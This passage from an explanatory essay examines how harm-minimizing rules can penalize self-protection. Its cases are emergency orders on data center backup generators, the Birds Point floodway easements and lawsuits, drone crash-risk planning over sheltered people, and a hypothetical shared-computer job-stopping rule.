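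The federal government took a similar step during a winter storm in January 2026. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes an order letting the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at large customers such as data centers as a last resort before cutting power to other customers. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* gave the same authority to PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. That order exempted hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and other critical sites.

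E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* traces the idea to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had complained that 35 gigawatts of backup generators across the country sat unused. For comparison, PJM warned during the storm that demand in its region could exceed 130 gigawatts for seven straight days, according to Utility Dive, an energy news site. Grid operators, not software, decide when to use these powers.

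The customers who bear the harm lose much less than a helmeted rider. A data center that switches to its generators pays for fuel and wear, and its neighbors may breathe more exhaust. It also has less backup if a generator fails. But cutting off households in freezing weather can kill people. The PJM order cites a report that a 2021 winter storm caused more than 200 deaths.

Some of the customers can also be paid. The Texas law creates a voluntary service in which large customers compete to sell reductions in demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. The law sets no payment for the compulsory orders that may follow. The PJM order allows recovery of costs through electricity rates.

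Companies therefore have little reason to give up their generators. Suppose an hour without power costs a data center $1 million and an hour on generators costs it $20,000. The generators then save $980,000 per hour of ordinary blackout. Ignoring the purchase price, compulsory use would have to total 49 times as many hours as ordinary blackouts to cancel that saving. A site without generators could also still lose power. Utility Dive reports that the Texas law requires large new customers, other than critical ones, to accept cuts when the operator starts disconnecting people.

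The Texas law's definition of backup leaves a gap. A site whose generators cover 49% of its demand doesn't count as having backup, but few companies would give up half their protection to avoid an occasional order. Generators that can export power to the grid don't count either, so a company that bought them to avoid the rule could help the grid more. The law and the orders are too recent to show whether companies have changed what they buy.

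Home batteries would be a harder case, though the Texas law and the federal orders don't apply to them. A battery may run down within hours, so if a utility always cut off battery owners first and for longest, they could have no power while neighbors without batteries still did. That would penalize buying a battery much as a harm-minimizing car penalizes wearing a helmet, and owners would have a reason to hide their batteries from the utility.

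### The floodway at Birds Point

Birds Point, Missouri, is near the junction of the Ohio and Mississippi rivers. The US Army Corps of Engineers can flood about 130,000 acres there, mostly farmland, to lower the river and protect Cairo, Illinois, and other places. *Divine Providence*, the Corps's history of the floodway, describes a plan drawn up after 1965 to blow up part of the levee when the river at Cairo reaches 58 feet and forecasters expect it to pass 60. Officers use the forecasts to decide whether to open the floodway. The Corps has opened it twice, in 1937 and 2011.

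The floodway is always in the same place, so its residents don't make themselves more likely to be flooded by protecting their homes. A farmer who raises a house on higher foundations keeps the whole benefit. But if a system compared expected damage before each flood and had to flood one of two similar districts, it would choose the one that had raised its buildings, much as a harm-minimizing car hits the helmeted rider.

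The government also paid for the right to flood the land, called a *flowage easement*. By 1942 it had bought easements for an average of $22.34 an acre, on land that was worth $50 to $150 an acre when it started buying in the late 1920s. When it changed the plan for opening the floodway, it bought modified easements for between $1 and $100 per tract. These payments don't depend on what an owner does later, so, like the fixed payment to crash victims, they leave owners with a reason to limit their losses.

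They did not keep people from putting more at risk. In the 1930s, about half the floodway was woodland. By the 1950s, farmers were using nearly 98% of it, and almost 10,000 people lived there. They may have judged the danger correctly. Engineers estimated that the floodway would flood once every 17 years with new dams in operation, and rich cropland can be worth farming even at that rate. In 1965 Congress approved higher levees that would reduce the expected frequency to once in 80 years. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example would predict this extra protection once people had moved in. The Corps still blew up the levee in 2011.

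Paying in advance did not make the flooding acceptable to everyone. In 1937 some residents, a few of them armed, stayed behind to raise the levee, and the governor sent the National Guard to protect the workers who were trying to open it. After seeing pictures of houses washing away, Edward Markham, the head of the Corps, concluded that no plan was satisfactory if it deliberately flooded people's homes, even if the government had already paid for the right to flood them.

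Missouri sued to stop the demolition during the 2011 flood and lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Flooding and Federal Projects* (2023). Nearly 70 people and firms, who owned about 60,000 acres of the floodway, joined a suit for damages, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2011). AgWeb's *Birds Point Levee* describes one farmer who found 250 acres under sand, nine feet deep in places. The modified easements had left owners a right to compensation for "excessive deposits of sand and gravel". A court dismissed many of the claims in 2012, then revived them after the Supreme Court decided in another case that temporary flooding can require compensation. The litigation ended in dismissals and settlements, without a clear ruling on what the government owed the owners.

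Some homeowners in Houston were more successful. In 2017, two federal dams held back water from Hurricane Harvey and flooded properties upstream, where few homes stood when the dams were built. The Corps had not bought easements for all the land that full reservoirs would cover. A court found the government liable and awarded the owners of six test properties $1,400 to $195,000 each. Awards for actual damage bring back the paradox of compensation, which the Corps could have avoided by buying the easements in advance.

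### Drones and roofs

When a drone loses power and falls over a city, people under a roof are less likely to be hurt than people outdoors. Engineers call this the *sheltering effect*. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) includes it in a route-planning model that estimates deaths based on how hard the drone would hit the ground and how much buildings and trees would soften the impact. All else equal, a planner that minimized expected deaths would fly over people indoors instead of people in a park.

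The protection a roof gives depends on the drone's energy at impact, which is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) cites estimates that a house can protect people from impacts below 2,700 joules and a commercial building from impacts below 13,500 joules. A 5 kg drone falling at 30 meters per second has 2,250 joules, so people inside a house would probably be safe. A 10 kg drone at the same speed has 4,500 joules and could come through the roof of a house, but probably not that of an office building.

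This shifts some risk toward people with protection, but it is unlikely to make anyone spend less time indoors. People have roofs for many other reasons, and the chance that a drone will fall on any particular building is tiny.

Software that picks emergency landing sites doesn't necessarily direct drones toward sheltered people. The experimental system in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) gives low vegetation a danger score of 0, people 1 and trees 3. People score low because the drone comes down by parachute, and trees score high because they hide what is underneath from the camera. So this system would choose a site with people in the open over one with trees that might be sheltering someone.

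*A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) describes a system for finding landing sites away from people. If a drone can land in an empty field, there is no need to choose whom to harm. The system uses satellite images and information about nearby places to detect crowds and temporary structures. In one test question, it has to sort possible landing sites on a Thursday morning during a nearby football match.

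### Saving work on a shared computer

In a hypothetical case, a shared computer has to stop one of two jobs to free up capacity, and software could make the whole decision. Stopping the job with the least unsaved work wastes the least computing time, but it makes users who save often more likely to have their jobs stopped.

Suppose a stopped job waits an hour before it can restart and loses any work since its last save. Saving takes no time, and the two users save at unrelated moments. One user always saves once an hour. The table shows how many minutes the other user can expect to lose in a forced choice.

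| How the computer chooses | If the other user saves hourly | If the other user saves every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the job with the least unsaved work | 40 | 59 |
| Picks at random | 45 | 32.5 |

Under the first rule, 11 times out of 12 the computer stops the job of the user who saves every ten minutes. Frequent saving still preserves 25 minutes of work on average when the computer crashes. But it sets the user back about 19 minutes in each forced choice, so it stops being worthwhile once there are more than about 13 forced choices for every ten crashes. A busy system that often stopped jobs to make room for others could easily pass that point.

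The operator could solve this by giving the user of any stopped job a fixed credit of one hour of computing time. The expected loss would then be about 4 minutes for a user who saved every ten minutes and 10 minutes for one who saved hourly. The computer could keep stopping the job with the least unsaved work, and users would again have a reason to save often.
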